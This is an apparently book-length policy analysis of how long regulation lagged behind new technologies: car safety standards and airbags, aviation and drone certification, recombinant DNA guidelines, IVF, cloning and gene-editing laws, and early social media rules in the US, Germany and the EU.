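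The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to set safety standards for all new vehicles and overrode state standards that differed from the federal ones on the same subject. The first deadline was 31 January 1967, less than five months after President Johnson signed the act. The government met it by using existing standards, including a list of 17 safety features it had written for its own cars. The first standards applied to cars built from 1 January 1968, less than 16 months after the signing.

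Officials still knew little about why people crashed. In the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966), Johnson admitted that nobody knew whether faulty brakes caused more accidents than drunk drivers, soft road edges or deer. The government could require seat belts without settling this, because belts protect people whatever causes the crash.

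### Twenty-nine years for the airbag

Seat belts became compulsory equipment, but few people wore them. The new regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), therefore looked for protection that required no action from the occupant. One candidate was the airbag, which an inventor had first tried to patent in 1952. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) dates its first notice on the subject to 2 July 1969.

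By 1972 NHTSA had a rule that required automatic protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. Manufacturers could use airbags or belts that closed around the occupant automatically. Chrysler sued. The court accepted the basic requirement but found the agency's description of its crash-test dummies too imprecise, so the agency had to revise the test. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) reports that NHTSA lost six of its first ten court cases over safety rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a device was practicable, which was hard to supply for devices that manufacturers had not yet adopted.

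In the meantime, most manufacturers chose a temporary alternative that stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it and gave itself a veto over any future rule that called for more than seat belts.

The airbag rule then changed with each administration. In December 1976 President Ford's transport secretary, William Coleman, suspended the requirement. He considered the technology feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor under President Carter, Brock Adams, cancelled the trial in 1977 and reinstated the requirement, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. In 1981 the Reagan administration delayed it, citing the car industry's financial difficulties, and then rescinded it.

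NHTSA justified rescinding the rule by arguing that it would no longer save many lives. In 1977 the agency had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency did not think the small safety gain justified the rule's cost of about $1 billion.

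The insurer State Farm challenged the decision, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, wrote that the requirement had been through about 60 rulemaking notices. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule with the kind of reasoning it would need to adopt one. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags, an option it had not discussed. The ruling made it harder for a new administration to drop a finished rule simply because it disliked the rule, though the Court did not order NHTSA to require airbags.

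In July 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a rule that again let manufacturers choose between automatic belts and airbags, with a phase-in from the 1987 model year. Only 12.5 per cent of occupants wore seat belts at the time. Dole promised to withdraw the rule if states with two-thirds of the population made seat belt use compulsory, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*. Many manufacturers started with automatic belts, but customers preferred airbags. By the 1992 model year, manufacturers had built ten million vehicles with a driver's airbag.

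Congress made airbags compulsory in December 1991, when much of the industry was already moving towards them. The requirement covered all new cars from the 1998 model year and light trucks from the 1999 model year, which began on 1 September 1998. By then, the transition had lasted almost seven years, and 29 years had passed since the first notice.

The delay probably led to many deaths, but estimates of the number vary. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 2000 it estimated that airbags would prevent 3,200 a year once every car and light truck had them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one included automatic belts and because about two-thirds of people wore ordinary belts by the late 1990s. Multiplying 12,000 by the years of delay would therefore greatly overstate the number of deaths.

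Despite the long delay, the first airbags were still dangerous for some people. By April 2000 NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 158 people, 92 of them children, while saving an estimated 5,303. The agency had discussed the danger to people sitting too close as early as 1977, and a contractor had shown in 1981 how to reduce it. But the standard required tests only with dummies the size of an average man. NHTSA allowed weaker airbags in 1997 and issued requirements to protect children and small adults in 2000.

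### The six dates for cars

The American dates are listed below in chronological order. The last date is uncertain because early studies of the federal standards disagreed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefits by taking more risks, but in 1976 GAO credited the standards with saving thousands of lives. Mashaw and Harfst note that, according to NHTSA's own research, much of the later fall in death rates would have happened without new safety technology.

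| Event | Date | Time between this date and the first federal design standards |
|---|---|---|
| First practical use | late 1890s | about 70 years |
| First binding rule aimed at cars (Connecticut's speed limit) | 1901 | about 67 years |
| Wide use | about 1920 | about 48 years |
| First widely recognised serious harm (Hoover's conference) | December 1924 | 43 years |
| Application of a comprehensive regime (federal design standards) | 1 January 1968 | none |
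| First evidence that the regime works | about 1976, disputed | about 8 years afterwards |

The first traffic law came only about five years after cars were first used, almost two decades before they were in wide use and 23 years before Hoover's conference. The first design standards under the 1966 act came 43 years after the conference, but less than 16 months after the act was signed. The last airbag deadline came almost 74 years after the conference. Driver rules also took a long time to complete. The first state licence laws date from 1903, and it took another 56 years, until 1959, for every state to test new drivers.

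## Aviation: an industry that asked for rules

The United States began requiring federal certificates for aircraft less than 14 years after the first scheduled airline began flying, and many people in the industry had campaigned for the requirement. American manufacturers had sold cars for about seventy years before cars had to meet federal design standards.

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903. It lasted 12 seconds, and for the next decade flying was mostly experiment and spectacle. In September 1908 Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, Orville Wright's passenger, became the first person killed in a powered aeroplane crash. The first laws came in 1911, when Connecticut began to register aircraft and license pilots, and Britain let its government close areas to aircraft. The first scheduled passenger airline to use aeroplanes opened in Florida on 1 January 1914.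 It carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay and closed within months.

### Britain and the Paris Convention

Britain wrote its civil aviation rules before its first airline services began. The government stopped civil flying during the First World War and kept the restrictions after the armistice while the Air Ministry under Winston Churchill wrote regulations, according to the Science and Industry Museum. Civil flying became legal again on 1 May 1919. The RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919* dates the first domestic airline service to 24 May and the first daily international service, from London to Paris, to 25 August.

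The rules were already detailed. The *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919* (The Edinburgh Gazette, 1919) required owners to register their aircraft and pilots to hold licences, renewed every six months. Before a new type of aircraft could carry paying passengers, the government had to approve its design, materials and workmanship, and the aircraft had to perform safely in flying trials. The manufacturer's employees could then inspect later aircraft of the same type under government-approved arrangements. A licensed inspector other than the pilot had to check each passenger aircraft every day it flew. Offenders faced up to six months in prison.

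Parliament had authorised these regulations in a hurry, through a bill that was due to expire on 1 January 1920 (Hansard, 1919). The Air Navigation Act of 1920 provided a permanent basis and allowed Britain to carry out the Paris Convention, the first major treaty on civil aviation.

Governments needed a treaty because aircraft cross borders. A conference in 1910 had failed to produce one. According to *The 1919 Paris Convention*, a history by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, negotiators built on that conference's work to draft the new treaty in seven months, and 27 states signed it on 13 October 1919. The treaty gave each state sovereignty over its airspace. It also required aircraft on international flights to carry certificates of airworthiness and their crews to hold licences, which other member states would normally recognise.

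The negotiators put the technical rules in annexes that were easier to amend than the treaty itself. Under the English text published by the Czech Chamber of Deputies, a permanent commission could amend most of the annexes by a three-quarters vote, but changes to the main articles needed every state's formal agreement. The treaty came into force in July 1922, almost three years after it was signed. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

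### Why American aviation wanted regulation

Until 1926 the United States had no federal licences for civil pilots or aircraft. After the First World War, pilots bought surplus military aircraft cheaply and toured the country as "barnstormers", performing stunts and selling short rides. Their crashes made it harder to persuade the public that flying was a safe way to travel. The archivist Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes how the early airlines also lacked suitable aircraft, airports and liability insurance. Without insurance, investors could lose everything in one accident.

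Aviation businesses therefore had a commercial reason to want federal rules. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, and the industry was too divided to lobby effectively. It also wanted more than safety rules. The law that eventually passed required the government to promote air commerce and authorised lights, radio aids, maps and weather reports for pilots, all at public expense.

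Several bills had failed before then. Many politicians distrusted the aircraft manufacturers because of their poor production record during the war, and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover. This changed in 1925, when Congress allowed the Post Office to hire private companies to carry airmail. The contracts offered a steady income and drew large investors into aviation. That September President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and published a report in just over a month. The Senate passed a bill in December, the House passed its own version in April, and Coolidge signed the final text on 20 May 1926.

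### What the 1926 act required

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made it illegal to fly an aircraft between U.S. states for business unless the owner had registered it. Registered aircraft needed certificates, as did their pilots and mechanics. The commerce secretary could demand the design calculations for a new aircraft and details of its materials. He also had to set traffic rules, including safe altitudes, and investigate accidents and publish their causes. Aviation regulators therefore had a source of evidence about crashes from the start, unlike car regulators.

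The act took effect at once, with a 90-day grace period before penalties. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped draft the act and became the first federal aviation regulator, issued the detailed rules on 31 December 1926, just over seven months after the signing. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's profile *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, owners, pilots and mechanics had until 1 May 1927 to apply, and those who did could carry on as before until 1 July. The penalty for failing to apply was $500.

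MacCracken offered the first pilot's licence to Orville Wright, who no longer flew. By the FAA's account, Wright declined, saying he didn't need a piece of paper to prove he had been first. MacCracken took the licence himself. The new system did not noticeably hold up manufacturers. They had nine types of aircraft approved by the end of June 1927 and 287 by January 1930, according to FAA figures.

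The act had one large gap. The House had wanted to license all pilots and aircraft, but the final version covered only those flying between states or abroad. Everyone using the federal airways had to obey the traffic rules, but barnstormers who stayed within one state didn't need a federal licence, and they included some of the pilots whose crashes had damaged the industry's reputation.

### How long the lag was

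The act came 22 years and five months after the Wrights' first flight, and 12 years and four months after the first scheduled airline. The second figure is the fairer measure, because in 1903 there were no passengers to protect and no industry to license, and nobody could have written a useful airworthiness standard. Even that figure includes the war and several years when hardly any airlines operated. If the count starts with the barnstormers in 1919, the lag is about seven years.

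The lag disappears if it is measured from the start of regular passenger service. Western Air Express, one of the first American airlines to offer such a service, began carrying passengers on 23 May 1926, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). That was three days after Coolidge signed the act. This timing doesn't show that Congress acted in time, because the lack of rules was one reason airlines had been slow to start. Measuring from this date also leaves out the people who had already died in barnstormers' aircraft.

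### Permission before use

Certification changes who suffers when the regulator is slow. An aircraft can't fly without a certificate, so the manufacturer loses money while it waits and has a strong reason to supply the evidence officials need. With cars, the public suffered from the long dispute over airbags. Some proposals for AI would copy the aviation model.

The disadvantage is regulatory delay. The 1926 act addressed this by giving anyone refused a certificate the right to a public hearing within 20 days of requesting one, and a decision within 10 days of the hearing's end.

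Certification also depends on how well officials check. The 1926 act allowed them to accept reports from the manufacturer's own staff, much as Britain had done in 1919, and the practice has continued. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world were able to ground the fleet within days of the second crash because an aircraft needs continuing permission to fly.

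Aviation rules for dangers that certification doesn't cover have often followed disasters, as rules do elsewhere. A crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting and led to a dispute over whether the government's navigation aids were to blame. The department that ran the aids also investigated the accident. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved regulation to a new authority with a separate board to investigate accidents, and added federal control of fares and routes.

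On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both planes were certified and had licensed crews, but they were in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart and pilots had to watch for each other. Congress voted money for radar and controllers. In the spring of 1958, airliners collided with military jets in two separate accidents. That August, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which put civil and military air traffic under a single agency, now the FAA.

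### How quickly the FAA writes rules

An agency with strong powers over new aircraft can still be slow to change its general rules. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) examined 76 significant rules, about 83 per cent of those the FAA worked on between fiscal years 1995 and 2000. The agency finished 29 of them, taking a median of about two and a half years from the formal start to the final rule, but six took ten years or more. The median leaves out 33 rules still in progress and 14 that the agency had dropped.

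It also leaves out the time before the agency started work on a rule. GAO looked at 20 rules that Congress had ordered and 12 that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended. The FAA began work within six months on about 60 per cent of the rules Congress ordered and a third of those the board recommended. It took at least five years to begin work on a quarter of the first group and a third of the second.

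Some of these delays came from real disagreement. The FAA waited more than seven years to start on a rule requiring child safety seats, partly because its own study suggested that the extra cost would lead some families to travel by other means, causing more deaths overall. When the safety board recommended better flight recorders for the Boeing 737 in 1999, the FAA started on a rule within a month.

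Deadlines had limited effect. In 1996 Congress gave the FAA 16 months to finish a rule after public comments closed, and the agency met this limit in 7 of 18 cases. Congress had also set individual deadlines for seven rules. The FAA met two of them, both of which required it only to begin work. The FAA reorganised its rulemaking in 1998, but the median times got longer over the next three years, even though it published fewer rules.

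### Drones

Aviation law covered drones from the start. The 1926 act defined an aircraft as any contrivance for flight "now known or hereafter invented", apart from parachutes and similar safety equipment, and later statutes kept a broad definition. The FAA relied on it when it fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 after he flew a small foam drone over the University of Virginia in 2011 to make a promotional video. A judge threw out the fine because no drone rule was in force, but in 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board ruled that the drone was an aircraft and that the general ban on reckless flying applied.

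The old law covered drones but suited them badly. Commercial operators needed special permission under rules written for aircraft with pilots on board, and had to wait for rules that suited drones. FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* notes that in 2012 Congress first told the agency to integrate drones into the national airspace. The deadline was September 2015. The same statute barred the FAA from making new rules for most hobby drones, so regulation lagged behind the concerns some people had about hobbyists.

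The FAA required owners to register their drones from December 2015. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. The main rule for small drones, those under 55 pounds, took effect on 29 August 2016 and generally kept them below 400 feet and within the operator's sight. Commercial operators had to pass a test, but their drones needed no airworthiness certificate. The FAA had therefore dropped the most expensive part of aircraft regulation for machines that could do less damage than conventional aircraft.

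Remote identification took longer. It requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position, so that police can trace it much as they trace a car by its number plate. Congress called for standards in July 2016, and the FAA published the final rule in January 2021. Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the agency delayed enforcement until March 2024, almost eight years after Congress asked for the standards.

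Drone flights beyond the operator's sight still need individual approval. General permission would help with deliveries, inspections and emergencies. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects it to transform such work if the safety system is sound. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule. The agency published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months late, and that date set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House review since July.

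The dispute is mainly about collisions. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes safety fears about the plan, and the FAA had already reopened public comments on the right-of-way rule in January. Caution delays a useful service, but it also protects pilots who might not see a drone coming.

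### The six dates for aircraft and drones

The dates below are for civil use in the United States. Aircraft count as widely used once about a quarter of Americans had flown, probably in the late 1960s. Deaths per passenger-mile fell sharply in the 1930s, but better engines, instruments and airframes explain some of the improvement, so the date for evidence is approximate.

| Event | Aircraft | Drones |
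|---|---|---|
| First practical use | January 1914 (scheduled airline) | 2005 (border surveillance) |
| Wide use | late 1960s | not reached; about 8 per cent of Americans owned one in 2017 |
| First widely recognised serious harm | September 1908 (Selfridge's death) | no clear date; a drone hit an army helicopter in September 2017, but nobody was hurt |
| First binding rule aimed at the technology | 1911 (Connecticut) | December 2015 (registration) |
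| Application of a comprehensive regime | 1 July 1927 | incomplete; small drones within sight from August 2016 |
| First evidence that the regime works | 1930s, approximate | none clear |

The comprehensive rules for aircraft began to apply almost 19 years after Selfridge's death, but about four decades before aircraft were in wide use. Design standards for cars came long after cars had reached that point.

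## Genetic engineering, IVF and cloning: rules that came early

American researchers had detailed safety rules for recombinant DNA by June 1976, about six years before the first medicine made with it went on sale. At that point, nobody had been hurt by the technology. The case is an exception to the claim that law always lags, but a narrow one, because most of the early rules were soft law.

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers use an enzyme to cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, add a gene from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides. Researchers reported the first experiments in 1972 and 1973.

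### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

The first warnings came from scientists in the field, who feared that a harmless microbe might become resistant to antibiotics, start to produce toxins or cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had done some of the earliest work, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. Berg and Singer, who had both helped to raise the alarm, write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many disliked it.

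In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They recommended that most experiments go ahead under physical containment, which meant safer laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using weakened microbes, such as bacteria that died in sunlight or needed nutrients found only in the laboratory. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot considers biological containment a major advance.

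An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, first met the day after the Asilomar conference. NIH released its guidelines 16 months later, on 23 June 1976. According to NIH (1976), they were stricter than the conference's recommendations. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, which ranged from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets in which scientists worked through attached gloves.

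NIH could move quickly because its director, Donald Fredrickson, already had the power to set conditions for the researchers it funded, without formal rulemaking. He held a public hearing anyway, but he issued the guidelines before NIH had finished assessing their environmental effects, which took until October 1977. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were becoming less effective at restraining scientists, and that opponents in several communities were pressing for local rules or bans.

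### Whom the guidelines bound

The guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, so they worked much like binding rules there. But a company that spent its own money had no legal duty to follow them.

Members of Congress tried to close this gap. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977 alone, while Fredrickson counts 12 over the two-year Congress. None reached the floor of either chamber, and scientists' organisations lobbied hard against them. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most companies complied voluntarily. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH, and some had asked for its approval before producing insulin and other proteins on a large scale. Those figures are weak evidence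 of compliance because they leave out the companies that never registered and do not show how carefully the others followed the guidelines.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, went further. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start, and they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions.

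On 7 February 1977, the Cambridge city council voted nine to none to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments and required institutions to try to monitor whether the experimental bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

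Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted a complete ban. A councillor quoted in Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* replied that scientists would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, and by 2000 Cambridge had more than 40 companies working with recombinant DNA, according to Lipson and Chalfen's *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (2000).

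Britain was the first of the two countries to impose a national duty on researchers. From 1 August 1978, they had to notify the authorities before starting work on genetic manipulation, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1978).

### Rules that were slow to loosen

The early American rules turned out to be too strict. At a meeting in June 1977, experts agreed that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous one. Within six months of the guidelines' release, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and the revision took from January 1977 to January 1979, longer than the 16 months needed to write the original rules.

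The new version of the NIH guidelines let anyone propose a change, and NIH then amended them about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted research with the *E. coli* strain that about 80 per cent of studies had been using. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from the technology.

Comprehensive rules came much later, and for different reasons. In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework that relied on existing statutes and divided oversight of biotechnology among the agencies that enforced them. The European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms in April 1990, one for work in laboratories and factories and the other for release into the environment. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide* explains that one motive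 was to stop differences between national rules from obstructing trade. Many officials and scientists soon considered the laboratory directive outdated and its paperwork disproportionate to the risk. The Community had begun a review by 1993 but did not adopt an amended version until October 1998.

### IVF: twelve years from birth to statute

In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the uterus. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Robert Edwards, one of the scientists responsible, had published a survey of the legal and ethical questions years earlier. According to the biographical article *Robert Edwards*, the British establishment, with few exceptions, refused to discuss these questions seriously until the birth.

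The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, when there were only about 40 IVF children in the world. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority with legal powers and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council (a public funder) and the doctors' professional college set up a voluntary licensing body to inspect clinics and laboratories in the meantime.

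Parliament nearly acted much sooner. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill, which would have banned embryo research and required a minister's permission for each use of IVF. Opponents then made long speeches until the bill ran out of time. *How Did We Get Here?* (2023), from the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign against the bill, credits later research with changing politicians' minds. As Parliament debated the eventual law, doctors in London announced the first births after genetic testing of embryos, which could help parents avoid passing on a serious disease. Powell's bill would have shortened the lag by several years but made that research illegal.

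The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November 1990, and its licensing system began operating in August 1991. *The early history of IVF in Australia* credits the state of Victoria with the first statute to control IVF, passed in 1984. The British law came more than 12 years after the first IVF birth but while IVF was still a fairly rare treatment, so whether it was early depends on the starting point.

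### Cloning: a fast ban and a doubtful definition

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Less than 11 months later, on 12 January 1998, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a treaty protocol that prohibited cloning human beings. Nineteen countries signed on the first day, according to Hansard. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) did not become binding until it came into force on 1 March 2001, and then only on countries that had ratified it.

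Britain had not signed, and its government believed the 1990 act already covered cloning. But the act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which Dolly's method did not involve. Parliament had also banned one form of cloning in 1990, but the ban described replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, and the Scottish scientists had used an egg. It was therefore unclear whether the law covered the new method, which is the kind of uncertainty Bennett Moses describes.

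An anti-abortion group took the question to court. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning, which became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. Six weeks later the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision (Hansard, 2002). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the reversal (Progress Educational Trust), which meant the act had covered cloned embryos from the start.

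The United States still has no general federal ban on human cloning, though some states have their own. The House of Representatives passed a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not. Almost everyone in Congress opposed the birth of a cloned child, but members disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, and neither side would accept a ban on the other's terms.

### Gene-edited babies

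In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The girls could pass the change on to their children. China had official guidelines against such editing but no specific criminal offence. A court still sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, which supports Dickinson's argument that general law can often deal with new conduct. A new provision of the criminal code, in force from 1 March 2021, made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo.

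Some European countries had binding rules about two decades before He's announcement, though none of them applied in China. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* reproduces an article that forbids interventions intended to alter the genes of a person's descendants. *Emerging ethical perspectives*, an article on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, explains that British law also prohibited clinics from transferring edited embryos to the uterus.

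### Why some of the rules came quickly

In the mid-1970s few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and most of them relied on NIH funding. NIH could therefore change what most researchers did by setting conditions on its grants. There was also little business for rules to disrupt. Genentech, one of the first companies founded to exploit the technique, opened in 1976 with no products on the market.

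Because the experts raised the alarm themselves, officials did not have to spend years discovering a possible problem, as they had with car crashes. Scientists also had a selfish reason to want national guidelines, which offered some protection against local bans. But they opposed a statute and helped defeat the bills in Congress. An early warning was also not enough by itself. Edwards gave one about IVF, but nobody in power had a ready way to act on it or much desire to do so.

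Moral agreement mattered most for cloning. Governments could quickly ban the birth of cloned babies because hardly anyone wanted them and no patients or clinics depended on it. IVF, however, had both grateful parents and determined opponents. The Warnock committee received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, and its members knew they could not reconcile the moral views behind them. The same kind of moral disagreement, over research on embryos, caused the American deadlock over cloning.

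### What Asilomar left out

Critics have often complained that Asilomar reduced a debate about genetic engineering to a question of laboratory safety. The conference did not consider the ethics or law of altering plants, animals and people. Critics also objected to scientists taking the lead on policies that affected everyone.

Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left these subjects out deliberately, because time was short, the applications were speculative, and the possible danger to public health was more urgent. This is a reasonable defence of a three-day meeting in 1975. The narrow agenda also helps to explain why the meeting succeeded, because biologists could agree on airtight cabinets and weakened bacteria without agreeing on whether anyone should redesign a human being. But the defence is weaker for what followed in the United States, where NIH's committee was responsible for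 safety and began with no members from outside science. The wider questions needed a different forum, and Britain provided one for embryos only after the first children had been born through IVF.

Berg himself had doubts at the height of the dispute. In a March 1977 television interview, recounted in the magazine Distillations, he defended the decision to speak out as right "in that time and place" but did not know whether he would do it again.

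### The six dates for recombinant DNA

Long use without an accident is poor evidence that the rules worked, because the original danger was probably very small. The date for wide use is approximate, since it is based on Talbot's report that thousands of laboratories were using the technique by 1983.

| Event | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|
| First practical use | 1982 (human insulin goes on sale), after the first experiments in 1972–73 |
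| Wide use | about 1983, in research |
| First widely recognised serious harm | none from the laboratory work that prompted the rules; a patient died in a gene-therapy trial in September 1999 |
| First binding rule aimed at the technology | February 1977 (Cambridge ordinance) |
| Application of a comprehensive regime | October 1991 (European directives); the United States has relied mainly on older statutes |
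| First evidence that the regime works | none clear |

For the reproductive technologies, the main lags were as follows.

| Technology | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | first birth, July 1978 | UK statute, November 1990 | 12 years 3 months |
| Human cloning | announcement of Dolly, February 1997 | UK ban, December 2001 | 4 years 9 months |
| Heritable gene editing | announcement of births, November 2018 | Chinese criminal provision in force, March 2021 | 2 years 3 months |

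The lag figure for cloning is counted from the cloning of a sheep. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, so the British ban came before the conduct it prohibited.

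## Social media: two decades to binding duties, and doubts about their effect

Two American laws passed in the 1990s, before the big platforms existed, shaped social media. One shielded online companies from lawsuits, and the other gave children some privacy online.

The liability shield for online services grew out of two defamation cases. In 1991 a federal court decided that CompuServe, an online service, was not responsible for forum content it did not review. In 1995 a New York court ruled against Prodigy, a rival, because screening its message boards for offensive posts made it look like a publisher. Companies were therefore safer if they moderated nothing. Congress changed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and removing material in good faith does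 not make a service liable. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection continued even after someone notified the company of a defamatory post.

Section 230 took effect eight years before Facebook opened. Like the employers' defences of the early railway age, it helped an industry grow long before any law restrained that industry. It protected companies that neglected abuse on their platforms, but it also let companies remove abuse without fear of being sued for what they missed.

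The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act followed in October 1998. It requires website operators to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children or the operator knows the child's age. Most platforms found it easier to ban under-13s and ask new users for a date of birth. Thirteen became the usual minimum age for social media, although Congress had chosen it with privacy and marketing in mind. Children could easily get around the check. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, looked at eight services in the first half of 2024 and found that many still relied on the age a child typed in (Medianet, 2025).

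### From launch to alarm

SixDegrees, an early social network, opened in 1997 and closed within a few years. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted anyone aged 13 or over from September 2006. According to Pew Research Center surveys, about a quarter of American adults used social networks by 2008 and half by 2011. More than half of teenagers who were online already had a profile by the end of 2006.

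In October 2006 Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after receiving cruel messages from a fake MySpace account. The case became national news in November 2007. Missouri extended its harassment law to electronic messages in 2008, and federal prosecutors charged a neighbour who had helped set up the account. They argued that breaking MySpace's terms of service was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a judge threw out the conviction in 2009. Both responses targeted the people who sent the messages and left MySpace's duties unchanged.

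Politicians turned against the platforms themselves about a decade later. In 2018 United Nations investigators said that Facebook had helped spread hatred in Myanmar, and newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2019 a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The lag is about ten years shorter if measured from 2018 than if measured from the Megan Meier case.

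### Germany, the EU and Britain

Germany tried soft law first. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the government that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In a test published in early 2017, Facebook removed 39 per cent of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, and Twitter removed 1 per cent. The justice minister presented a bill that March, and parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act on 30 June 2017.

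The act covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. From January 2018 they had to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, or risk a fine of up to €50 million. Critics warned that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe, and within days Twitter had blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic*. In July 2019 the authorities imposed the first penalty, fining Facebook €2 million for inadequate reporting of complaints. Facebook had counted only 886 complaints in six months, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000. It had made its complaint form hard to find and left other complaints out of the total.

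European Union law replaced most of the German act in May 2024. Since 2000 the EU had protected companies that hosted other people's content from liability for it, as long as they removed illegal material once they knew about it. The Digital Services Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 and the EU adopted in October 2022, kept that protection and added duties. Platforms must explain why they remove a post and let the user appeal. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The larger platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and the act applied in full from 17 February 2024. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

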